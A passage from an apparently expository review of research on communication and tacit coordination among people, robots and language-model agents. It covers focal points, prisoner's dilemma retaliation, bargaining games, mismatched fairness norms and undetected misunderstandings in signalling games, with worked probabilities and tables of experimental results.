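Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, then sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability rises to 1, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching will therefore be certain that grass is forbidden, even though it may be allowed.

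Milli and Dragan prove a general result about this mistake. Let H₀ be a person who just pursues the goal and R₀ a robot that assumes this. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ a robot that expects such teaching. If U is the payoff that the person and the robot share, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof has three steps. First, R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with a teacher. Second, teaching is at least as good as not teaching when the robot is R₀. Third, R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ does no better with H₀. Therefore, expecting a lesson when there is none is at least as bad as missing a lesson when there is one.

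Milli and Dragan suggest that building R₀ may be safer. The proof supports this for a designer who wants to limit the worst case, but it doesn't show that R₀ is better on average. R₁ does at least as well as R₀ with a real teacher, so the choice depends on how common teachers are and how serious each mistake is.

Milli and Dragan's data from people support R₀ more strongly. In an earlier experiment, 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or cost two points. Some knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan had both robots infer from these paths which colours were safe. R₁ did worst with people who weren't teaching. More surprisingly, it did slightly worse than R₀ even with people who were teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant.

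Part of the reason is that people don't always teach as the model expects. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, R₁'s accuracy fell to 90% and R₀'s hardly changed. But at 90%, R₁ would still have been more accurate than R₀, so real people must depart from the model in other ways too.

### Reading hostility into retaliation

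A retaliating agent and a selfish one can make the same move. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five points and the other gets none. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so their interests conflict.

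Imagining an agreement doesn't remove the conflict. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) sets out an early version of virtual bargaining, in which an agreement is feasible only if neither player's most tempting way of breaking it would hurt the other. An agreement to cooperate is not feasible here, because a player who breaks it gains two points and the other loses three. Repeating the game gives both players a reason to cooperate, since each can punish the other later, but it also requires each to interpret the other's defections.

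The agents in the study ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small language model, and played 30 rounds per game. To make intentions harder to read, the researchers reversed each agent's choice with a probability of 10%. The agents knew this could happen, but not how often. A partner who always means to cooperate would thus defect 10% of the time, and one who always means to defect would do so 90% of the time, the same numbers as in the marked box example. An agent that starts out 95% sure of a cooperative partner should be 68% sure after one defection and 19% sure after two.

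In one game without messages, two agents that had not been told to be kind or deceptive cooperated until round 6, when one defected to see how the other would react. Each then responded to the other's previous move, so one went back to cooperating just as the other retaliated. By round 20, both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected for the rest of the game. Each belief was correct only because the other agent held the same one, and more evidence couldn't change either belief because every defection confirmed both.

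In a game where players could send messages, two such agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote that it was defecting this time but hoped they could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept cooperating after that.

The difference across all games was smaller than these two cases suggest. After a round of mutual defection, a neutral agent returned to cooperation in the next round with a probability of 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. If these probabilities stayed constant, a return would take an average of about 11 rounds without messages and between four and five with them. Agents that the researchers had told to care about their partner intended to cooperate in 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them.

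It also isn't certain that messages helped by correcting beliefs about aims. They let the agents announce their next moves, which would let them coordinate again whatever they believed about each other's aims. The agents had reason to believe these announcements, since neutral agents almost never promised to cooperate and then defected.

An agent might also recover without messages if it considered what its own moves had led the other to believe. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a simulated player that does this, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its partner's points in proportion to B, its belief that the partner is a Reciprocator too:

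utility = own points + B × partner's points.

Suppose the agent can give up one point so that its partner gains three. It should do so if 3B > 1, that is, if B is above one third. It starts with B = 0.5 and, in the simplest simulations, divides the remaining probability equally between a selfish partner and an always generous one. The table shows what it should believe after its partner declines to give, if players do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time.

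| Situation in which the partner declines | Probability that a Reciprocator would decline | That a selfish player would | That a generous player would | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move of the game | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| The Bayesian Reciprocator has just declined, by accident | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

In the first row, the refusal is probably selfish, so the Bayesian Reciprocator stops giving. In the second, the accident would have lowered another Reciprocator's B to 0.17, giving it good reason to refuse. The refusal therefore makes the partner look more like a Reciprocator, and the Bayesian Reciprocator keeps giving. The agents in the silent game could not make this distinction because they reacted mainly to the other's latest defection.

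Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let different kinds of players compete over many generations, with the more successful kinds becoming more common. When pairs played nine rounds, Reciprocators did better than selfish players as long as errors affected fewer than 30% of actions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative strategies that follow fixed rules, such as copying the partner's last move, broke down when the error rate exceeded 10%.

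Reciprocators coped less well with errors in what they saw. In simulations where players met only once and judged each other by watching everyone's games, selfish players took over when about 7.5% of observations were wrong. A Reciprocator assumes that others saw the same events, so after a misperception it is wrong about both what a player did and what the others believe.

### Whether to go on assuming cooperation

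Players could respond to these failures by no longer assuming that their partners are cooperative, but this would make many signals useless. In the example with the marked box, the mark did not distinguish "target" from "avoid", so all of the Receiver's confidence came from the prior. A Receiver with even prior odds could have learned nothing from the mark. Similarly, one token can convey where two bananas are only if the Receiver assumes that the Sender is trying to help. People who had to establish each other's good intentions before interpreting anything could hardly begin to communicate.

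But a Receiver can rely on an assumption without treating it as certain. Whether its prior on "target" is 0.95 or 1, the Receiver opens the same box at first. With a prior of 1, it never changes its reading, so a mistake could last forever. Suppose instead that the prior is 0.95 and the Receiver switches to "avoid" as soon as that becomes more likely. Each failure divides the odds of "target" by nine and each success multiplies them by nine, so the Receiver switches once it has had two more failures than successes. If the original reading is wrong, this takes 2/(0.9 − 0.1) = 2.5 rounds on average. If it is right, the chance of ever abandoning it is only (0.1/0.9)² = 1/81.

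Chater also argues for keeping the assumption provisional because a Receiver can use it to interpret a signal without believing that it is true. Two sworn enemies playing the banana game would both know that a token means "banana here", and both might expect the other to use it as a trap. They work out the meaning by asking what they would agree on if they were cooperating, and then decide, as a separate step, whether to trust the signal. In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for protecting themselves against misinformation, which this second decision requires.

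People seem to revise their ideas about what their partner is doing. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, had pairs decide 30 times, without communicating, whether to press a button. In a typical round, a player who pressed alone got seven points and the other got three. If both pressed, they got nothing, and if neither did, they got one point each. Each player had a colour, and both saw a coloured die rolled before each round. They could let the player whose colour came up press the button, but the opposite rule would work just as well, so they had to find out which rule their partner was following.

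A model in which players track when their partner presses and adjust their own part predicted 67.0% of choices in the first experiment, compared with 61.5% for a model that learned only from its own rewards. But the first model best described only 36 of the 118 players, so many of the others may not have looked for a shared plan.

Openness to revision helps only if the Receiver considers the right alternatives. The Bayesian Reciprocator knew in advance which kinds of players it might meet, which a real agent usually doesn't. Milli and Dragan tried to improve R₁ by letting it assume a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour. The mixture matched people's actions much better, but R₁'s inferences got no more accurate. They also constructed a case in which the better model of behaviour leads to worse inferences, because the prior is also wrong and the worse model's errors happen to compensate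 for it.

A Receiver also needs to find out that something has gone wrong. In the second banana experiment, nobody saw what was in the boxes they opened, so a Receiver could have misread every mark and still finished the session as confident as they began it.

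## Tacit coordination games from human experiments, played by language models

The second banana experiment removed feedback but kept the signal. Tacit coordination games remove the signal as well. Players therefore can't misread a message, but they can still be wrong about what the other player finds obvious.

### Focal points and how people find them

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. People who chose at random would match once in a hundred attempts on average. People do better than that because many choose 1, 50 or 100, which are examples of the focal points studied by the economist Thomas Schelling. The payoffs don't explain these choices, because every matching pair is a Nash equilibrium and wins the same prize. Choosing 37 would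 work as well as choosing 50 if both players expected it.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested two explanations of how people find these options in *Explaining Focal Points*. In one of them, cognitive hierarchy theory, players share beliefs about which option people are drawn to before they think strategically, and they choose based on those beliefs. Suppose the options are Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, and 40% of people are drawn to Florida and 15% to each of the others. Two people who followed their inclinations would match with probability 0.4² + 4 × 0.15² = 0.25. If everyone knows that Florida is the favourite and chooses it for that reason, they always match.

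The other explanation is team reasoning, in which a player asks which way of choosing would work best if both players adopted it, much as in virtual bargaining. The player might then choose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States, even if hardly anyone is drawn to it. Both ways of thinking are sensible, but a player who used one would fail to match a player who used the other.

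The experiments took place in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Aharon and colleagues, who reuse the data, put the number of participants at around 50 and use 14 questions from each city. Each question offered a list of options, with one of three instructions:

- "Pick": choose an option.
- "Guess": guess what another participant chose.
- "Coordinate": choose the same option as a partner who is trying to do the same.

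If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, people who are coordinating should choose much as they do when guessing, while team reasoning allows them to choose differently. Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and for cognitive hierarchy in the other. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) describes how people find focal points as an open question, and tests team reasoning against a simpler idea, that players assume their partner chooses at random and pick the best reply. That idea can only explain choices between options with different payoffs, because options that pay the same are equally good replies to a random partner.

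### Measuring agreement

The coordination index is the probability that two randomly drawn players chose the same option. If n players take part and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

coordination index = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose ten players split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9) = 36/90 = 0.4.

An index of 0.4 is further above chance with ten options than with three, so researchers often multiply the index by the number of options to get the normalised coordination index. In this example, it is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Players who choose at random score 1 on average, however many options there are, and if all players agree, their score equals the number of options. A score of 1.2 is therefore only slightly better than chance, even though six of the ten players made the same choice.

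In Amsterdam, people averaged 1.12 when picking, 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating. In Nottingham, they averaged 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. The Amsterdam participants could hardly guess each other's choices but coordinated quite well, which suggests that they coordinated on options they didn't expect anyone simply to pick. This is what team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham, guessing worked almost as well as coordinating, as cognitive hierarchy theory would suggest.

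### How well language models match each other

Aharon and colleagues gave the same questions to more than 20 language models. Their main analysis covers seven whose weights anyone can download: three versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orderings of the options. In the guessing and coordination tasks, the prompt described the model's partner as another language model.

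The table gives the average normalised index for people and for two families of models. The researchers combined the answers of all the large models in each family before calculating the index.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
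| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match or beat people almost everywhere, but they also score highly when merely picking an option, with no partner to match, which suggests that their results are not mainly due to skill at coordinating. Their picks agree because the runs come from the same few models, which tend to favour the same options, whereas people have different tastes. Compared with picking, the instruction to coordinate raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but raised the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29.

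Two copies of one model can coordinate whatever the reason their answers agree, but similarity helps less when the partner is a different model. When Aharon and colleagues combined all seven models, the models still did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but people did clearly better at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. The researchers write that people also beat models from a single family on these Nottingham tasks, but their averages show Llama ahead of people on both and Qwen ahead at guessing.

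The researchers also tested three closed models, GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They conclude that both open and closed models often coordinate as well as people or better, but fail when the answer depends on common sense about numbers or on subtle cultural knowledge. The paper plots the closed models' scores but doesn't discuss them individually. Its explanations of why models fail are based on open models, whose full reasoning the researchers could read.

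Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B from low to medium or high did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option on the list.

Taking the first option is not a bad rule in itself. Two models that see the same list in the same order will match every time if they both follow it. But the order varied between runs. If a different option came first in each of the three orderings, a model that always took the first option would split its 90 answers evenly among three of them. With five options on the list, that gives a normalised index of

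5 × 3 × (30 × 29)/(90 × 89) ≈ 1.63.

The rule works only if the order of the list is common ground between the players, and the prompt did not indicate that it was.

### Where models and people see different focal points

The models did worst, compared with people, on the first three questions in this table. All four come from Nottingham.

| Options | People's usual choice when guessing | Models' usual choice |
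|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first |
| Win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing, win a trophy | Win money | Win chocolate when coordinating, no clear favourite when guessing |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |

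The gap between people and models was widest on the prize question. When coordinating, people scored 4.33 out of 5 and the models scored 2.71. The models scored slightly higher, 2.8, when they were only picking.

The researchers compared the kinds of options favoured by people and by GPT-oss-120B at high reasoning effort. They had GPT-5.2 classify the answers using a scheme that Sarit Kraus and colleagues proposed in 2000. Under this scheme, an option can stand out as the only one with some property, the only one without it, the centre of a symmetrical set, or the largest or smallest. In Nottingham, people's choices drew on most of these four categories, while the model concentrated on central options. In Amsterdam, the model's choices were more evenly spread, and people moved from the largest or smallest options when picking and guessing to options that lacked a property the others shared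 when coordinating.

Aharon and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt. In the "saliency" prompt, they recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. In the "all-features" prompt, they explained the four ways an option can stand out and asked the model to use them. In the "culture" prompt, they told the model that it was in Amsterdam or Nottingham with a human partner from the same city, and asked it to choose what such a person would like.

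Only the "culture" prompt clearly improved the combined models' scores, which then matched or exceeded people's in both cities. Llama's average score when coordinating rose from 2.24 to 2.59 on the Amsterdam questions and from 2.50 to 2.66 on the Nottingham questions. Qwen's rose from 1.92 to 2.80 on the Amsterdam questions and from 2.14 to 2.31 on the Nottingham questions. With this prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time on the question about times of the week and scored 4.74.

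The prompt also had odd effects. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year, and it chose red from a list of colours because that is the club's colour. A model that has detailed information about a city can still fail to predict which facts a resident would think of when trying to match a stranger's choice.

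The list of American states and one Canadian province shows why a higher index can be misleading. The "culture" prompt didn't help there, but the "saliency" prompt led the models to choose Ontario almost every time. Their index when coordinating rose to 2.86, nearly the same as people's 2.88. But the people had mostly chosen Florida, so one of them paired with one of the models would usually fail to match.

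The researchers also tested this more directly by mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B and comparing the mixture's index with that of people alone. The table shows the change in the index when the task was to coordinate.

| Prompt | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| "Saliency" | +0.01 | −1.04 |
| "All-features" | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| "Culture" | −0.09 | −0.49 |

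In Nottingham, every version of the model made the group less coordinated. The "culture" prompt removed a little under half of this loss of coordination, and the "saliency" prompt increased it. These figures probably understate the problem for a person paired with a model, because the mixed group also contains pairs of two people and pairs of two model answers.

The "culture" prompt named the city but also replaced the artificial partner with a human one, so it isn't clear which change helped. The first option may be a reasonable guess at what another language model would choose, and the original prompt gave no reason to think about people.

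If a person who favours Florida wrote "take the obvious one" to a model that favours Ontario, the model could go to Ontario without noticing any ambiguity, and the two would be at cross-purposes. Tacit coordination games reveal such differences in what stands out to each player, but they can't show whether a message would have resolved or hidden them.

The same researchers also looked for focal points outside the laboratory, using records of 65 missing hikers. A model saw a map centred on the point where the search began and had to predict where the hiker was found. Four alternative prompts asked it to consider how people move and which terrain features would attract them. The best prompt reduced the average error by only 11 metres. For 36 incidents that GPT-5.5 had classified as focal, because the hiker was near a feature such as a trail junction or lake, the average error fell from 2,580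 to 2,410 metres. For the 19 incidents that met a stricter classification by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it fell from 3,086 to 2,882 metres. Both classifications relied on maps showing where the hiker was found, so a search team couldn't know in advance whether the prompt would help.

### The Bargaining Table

Players in the Bargaining Table want to agree but prefer different agreements, whereas players in the Amsterdam and Nottingham games don't care which option they match on. A blue player and an orange player each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, and disks of different values lie on other squares. At the same time and without communicating, each player assigns every disk to blue or orange. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player receives its value and the other gets nothing. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

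For a disk worth three points, the payoffs are as follows, with blue's first.

| | Orange assigns it to blue | Orange assigns it to orange |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue assigns it to blue** | 3, 0 | −0.6, −0.6 |
| **Blue assigns it to orange** | −0.6, −0.6 | 0, 3 |

If blue expects orange to claim the disk, blue should give it up, since getting nothing is better than losing 0.6. If blue expects orange to give it up, blue should claim it. The same holds for orange, so both outcomes in which one player claims the disk and the other gives it up are Nash equilibria.

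The score for the whole game is the sum of the scores for each disk, so a player can always gain by giving way on a disputed disk. A combination of definite choices is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the players agree about every disk. Each of the two players can assign k disks in 2ᵏ ways, so there are 4ᵏ combinations, of which 2ᵏ are equilibria. With five disks, 32 of the 1,024 combinations are equilibria. Aharon and colleagues give the number of combinations as 2ᵏ⁺¹, which is correct only for a single disk.

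The focal point on the board is to give each disk to the nearer player. In one game, five disks are worth 12 points in total, and this rule gives each player six. If both players claimed everything, each would lose 2.4 points. If blue followed the rule and orange claimed everything, blue would lose 1.2 points and orange would get 4.8, less than the six it would get by following the rule.

Mizrahi and colleagues collected choices from 93 university students who played both roles. They compared the students with simple programs and with an adaptive program trained on data from 38 more students. Aharon and colleagues recalculated both players' scores from these data and added language models. The next table shows the average scores over ten games when a person played orange.

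| Blue player | Blue's score | Orange's score | Share of disk value in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 36% |
| Program that claims every disk | 37.5 | −11.1 | 53% |
| Program that assigns disks to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 26% |
| Adaptive program | 36.1 | 16.0 | 36% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 | 39% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 | 30% |

The last column is calculated from the scores. Two players who claim every disk lose 20.8 points each, so the disks must be worth a total of 20.8/0.2 = 104 points. For each point in dispute, the pair loses 1.4 points, which is the point itself plus a penalty of 0.2 for each player. Two people earned 51.4 points together, 52.6 less than the maximum, so they must have disagreed about disks worth 52.6/1.4 ≈ 38 points, or 36% of the total.

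GPT-oss-120B behaved much like the program that follows the nearest-player rule. Its human partners did better than they had with other people, and so did the model. GPT-oss-20B earned the same as the larger model, but its partner earned much less. As in the other games, more reasoning didn't improve the results.

The program that claimed everything got the highest individual score, because people had made reasonable concessions, assigning almost half of the total value to blue. Two players who both claimed everything would each have scored −20.8. GPT-oss-120B didn't exploit people's concessions even when the prompt asked it to maximise its own payoff. With that instruction it scored 27.3, slightly lower than without it.

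It isn't possible to tell from the scores why players disagreed. If both claim a disk, they may both be greedy, or each may believe that a fair division would give them the disk. Greed can't explain the disagreement if each player assigns the disk to the other.

### When two cooperative agents disagree about fairness

In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues study what happens when agents follow different ideas of a fair split. Their example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets four points and the second gets one. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets two points. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

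When the players repeat the game, several ideas of what they should do are plausible. Stastny and colleagues describe these ideas as welfare functions, which rank the possible outcomes by how good they are for the players as a group.

| What the welfare function maximises | What the players should do | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| The total | Always choose Bach | 4 and 1 |
| The lower of the two scores | Always choose Stravinsky | 2 and 2 |
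| The product of the two scores | Alternate | 3 and 1.5 |

The totals are 5, 4 and 4.5, and the products are 4, 4 and 4.5, so each function selects a different row. But in the prisoner's dilemma, all of these functions recommend that both players cooperate, so an agent can do well without deciding which kind of fairness it follows.

Stastny and colleagues trained each agent to learn a cooperative policy that maximises its welfare function, and a punishment policy that it switches to when its partner departs from the cooperative one. Some agents maximised the pair's total points, and others used a welfare function that penalises inequality and favours the equal split. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs. Two agents that maximised the total averaged 3.87 and 0.97 points per round, and two that avoided inequality got two points each. When the researchers paired one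 agent of each kind, neither got any points.

Both players got nothing regardless of which one maximised the total and which one avoided inequality. The first player earns more from Bach and the second from Stravinsky. If the first maximises the total and the second avoids inequality, each chooses the outcome it prefers. If they swap functions, the first chooses Stravinsky and the second chooses Bach, so each chooses the outcome the other prefers and they still fail to match.

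This brings the game closer to cross-purpose communication. After the first round, a player's choice is also evidence of what that player is trying to do. An agent built in this way can interpret a departure from its own plan only as defection, even if its partner is cooperating according to a different plan. It punishes the partner for apparent selfishness, and the partner sees the punishment as selfishness too. The players have a conflict of interest, but this doesn't explain why they earn nothing, since each would gain by accepting either concert.

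Agents can also learn incompatible plans without anyone choosing a welfare function for them. The researchers trained 40 pairs with LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its own learning affects the other's. Most pairs settled near one of the three outcomes in the table. Agents that trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34 points, while agents from different pairs averaged 1.30 and 0.70.

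One possible remedy is to let agents announce which welfare functions they would accept. If their lists overlap, they draw one at random from the overlap, and otherwise each falls back on its own default. If both accept the total and the equal split, the first player averages 3 points and the second 1.5. But the first could earn 4 by accepting only the total, and the second could earn 2 by accepting only the equal split. If both do this, their lists don't overlap and they get nothing.

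When players don't care which option they match on, as in the Nottingham questions, they lose nothing by accepting every option. When their interests partly differ, a flexible agent avoids breakdowns but gives its partner a reason to be inflexible. Stastny and colleagues still think flexibility may be reasonable, because the outcome is so bad when both players insist on their preferred options.

### Preparing rules in advance

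If agents share a goal, their designers can give them a convention in advance. The 2026 paper *Great Minds Think Alike* proposes one such method, Contextual Tacit Communication, for language models that control robots or simulated characters. These agents often see only part of their surroundings. Without messages, each tends to make a local plan, so two agents may both try to fetch the same object.

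The method looks for such clashes beforehand. It uses a language model to score how well the agents' decisions serve the team, and identifies actions that lead to conflict or duplicated work in a particular situation. It then stores these cases as rules in plain language. During a task, each agent looks up the rules that fit its situation and adds them to its prompt. The agents exchange no messages at that stage, and the underlying model needs no further training.

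On three sets of cooperative tasks, agents with these rules cooperated better than the baselines and needed less running time than methods that rely on messages. *Mind-Map Agent*, which uses two of the same test environments, instead keeps the messages but gives each agent a structured memory that separates the dialogue from the task state and the plan. This reduces redundant messages.

The rules in Contextual Tacit Communication serve the same purpose as a focal point does for people, by making one division of labour the expected one. Despite the name, one agent doesn't have to signal to another through its actions. The rules should help most when every agent has the same ones. Agents from different developers might each have learned to leave the nearest object to the other, and then neither would pick it up.

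## Misunderstandings that go unnoticed, and how agents repair them

Two agents that each leave an object for the other to pick up can see that something went wrong. But a misunderstanding can also lead to the result both agents wanted, and then neither has a reason to attempt a repair, which means detecting and correcting the misunderstanding. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) designed a signalling game in which this happens about half the time.

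### Full reward with opposite meanings

The Sender sees a light that is either red or green and sends a signal. The Receiver, in another room, sees only the signal and opens or closes a switch. For each colour, one position of the switch earns both players a point and the other costs both a point, but the players don't know which is which. The Sender never sees the switch, so the players share only the signal and the reward. Each agent plays both roles during the game, and the signals have no meaning at first.

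An agent keeps separate records for its two roles. As Sender, it adds up the rewards that followed each signal it sent for each colour. As Receiver, it adds up the rewards that followed each action it took in response to each signal. In both roles, it comes to prefer choices that were rewarded.

Suppose red calls for an open switch and green for a closed one. Agent A beeps for red and buzzes for green, but as the Receiver, it closes the switch after a beep and opens it after a buzz. Agent B does the opposite in both roles. The table shows every kind of round they can play.

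| Sender | Light | Signal | What the Receiver does | What the Sender would have done after this signal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Beep | Opens the switch | Closed it | +1 |
| A | Green | Buzz | Closes the switch | Opened it | +1 |
| B | Red | Buzz | Opens the switch | Closed it | +1 |
| B | Green | Beep | Closes the switch | Opened it | +1 |

Every round succeeds, although the agents disagree about both signals. A associates a beep with a red light and a closed switch, while B associates it with a green light and an open switch. If A assumed that B responds to a beep as A does, it would wrongly conclude from the rewards that red calls for a closed switch.

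This can happen because A's messages to B and B's messages to A develop as two separate codes. Each code works if the Sender's habits fit the Receiver's, and nothing in the game makes the two codes agree. Kondylidis and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with two agents, each time for 10,000 rounds, and the agents always ended up earning essentially the full reward. In about 40% of runs, the Receiver nearly always did what the Sender would have done after the same signal, and in another 40% it almost never did.

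According to Abbaschian, a player should start a repair once q, the probability of a misunderstanding given everything the player has observed, reaches some threshold γ. In this game, A and B earn full reward whether or not their meanings agree, so they can't find out from their successes whether they have misunderstood each other. By Bayes' rule, each success leaves q unchanged, so if q starts at one half, it is still one half after a thousand successes.

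The players in the simulated Tacit Communication Game came to hold opposite beliefs about a message after it failed, whereas A and B hold theirs because their messages keep succeeding. A and B are communicating at cross-purposes, at least in the loose sense that applies to such simple agents, but no cross-purpose failure occurs.

### What a third agent changes

The failure comes when a new agent, C, joins them. C hears A beep when the light is red and B beep when it is green. C responds the same way regardless of who beeped, so its response is always wrong for one of them. C's own beeps have the same problem, since A responds to a beep by closing the switch and B responds by opening it.

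If all three kept using these two signals as they do now, A and B would still earn a full point when they played each other, but rounds between C and either of them would average zero. With six equally common combinations of Sender and Receiver, the average reward would be (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6 = 1/3.

After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was 0.80. This average includes the groups whose original agents already shared their meanings. Those groups returned to full reward with the newcomer, while groups whose agents had learned opposite meanings generally did not recover.

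Groups of three that could all interact from the start hardly ever had this problem. They earned an average of 0.99, and the Receiver did what the Sender would have done in 98% of rounds. In a group of A, B and C, C has only one response to a beep, so A and B can both succeed with C only if they beep for the same colour. The same is true of every other pair of Senders, so all three have to use one code. When a fourth agent joined, their average returned to 0.99.

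The third agent helps only if every pair interacts. In another version, two of the three agents could not play each other at first. The group earned 0.99, but the Receiver's action matched what the Sender would have done only half the time. After the researchers lifted the restriction, the average reward was 0.71 at the end. Four agents split into two groups had the same problem when they could play only members of the other group.

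Kondylidis and colleagues suggest that a larger population could use a team of three agents for "misunderstanding detection". Once these three succeed with each other in every situation, their meanings must be the same. Any other agent that succeeds with one of them in both roles must then have those meanings too.

The way the established pairs learned may have made them especially slow to change. The agents experimented less and less over the first 5,000 rounds and then stopped. By the time C arrived, thousands of rewards had reinforced A and B's old habits, and the two kept rewarding each other for them. Agents that kept experimenting might adapt better.

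### Whether people notice a conversation going wrong

The agents in this game had only rewards as evidence. People in conversation have much more, but they don't always use it. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014), pairs of students chatted by instant message for 15 minutes. Each student saw a differently coloured version of the same cartoon of five famous people, and the pair had to find the differences.

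The two students didn't know that another pair was doing the same task with a cartoon of five other people. Four times, the software crossed the two conversations for 30 seconds, so each student received messages from a stranger under the label "Partner". Afterwards, although all of these students had received messages meant for somebody else, the researchers told them that half of the participants had, and offered them $3 for guessing correctly whether they were among them.

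The researchers then repeated the experiment with 20 new students, who discussed which of the five people they would most and least like to spend a day with. They also ran both tasks with ten people whose conversations they never crossed.

| | Finding differences | Discussing the people | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that their conversation had been crossed | 11 of 19 (58%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 21 of 34 (62%) |
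| The same, counting only blatant cases | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 11 (73%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Said so although nobody had crossed it | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The first two rows leave out six students whose guess contradicted everything else they had reported. In the blatant cases, a message suddenly mentioned a person or thing that wasn't in the student's cartoon, and an outside judge also recognised the conversation as crossed.

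Only 30% of people in normal conversations said theirs had been crossed, which is a better baseline than a coin toss. By that comparison, the students seem to have noticed something, even though none of the detection rates was significantly better than chance at 50%. Suppose a share s of them really noticed, and the others still said "crossed" 30% of the time. A detection rate of 62% then means s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.62, which gives s ≈ 0.46. The estimate is rough because the groups were small and the researchers had already excluded some of the students who were probably guessing.

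The messages contained plenty of evidence of the mix-up. Four judges who knew what to look for misclassified only one of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first task and four of the 20 from the second. When the researchers described such a mix-up to 20 other students and professors, all expected the partner to notice.

Galantucci and Roberts suggest two reasons why people missed it. First, people also use conversation to maintain relationships, and correcting someone can be awkward. Second, people expect messages to be relevant, so they look for an interpretation that makes a strange message fit. This habit usually helps, and it let Receivers in the banana game understand a token they had no agreed code for, but it can also hide a mistake.

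### Language models that can talk before they act

Language models can ask each other what they mean, which should make repair easier. In the negotiation game by Yao and colleagues, two agents bought resources for private projects, and each could send up to five messages before a purchase. If their orders together exceeded the supply of any resource, which the researchers call an overdraw, both agents got nothing. The researchers used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it saw all the information, so the models' poorer results in pairs shouldn't come from an inability to work out the best plan.

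They ran 720 games of four rounds each and identified four kinds of failure.

| Failure | What happens | How much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| No shared history | The agents have no earlier rounds to build on. | Erasing one agent's memory between rounds lowered the share of rounds with the best joint plan by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, but not for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. |
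| Sticking to an early plan | The agents repeat a purchase that was acceptable but not the best. | They did this in 29.2% of the rounds where they could have improved on such a purchase. |
| Splitting equally | Both ask for the same amount, although their projects need different amounts. | This happened in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those fell short of the best result. |
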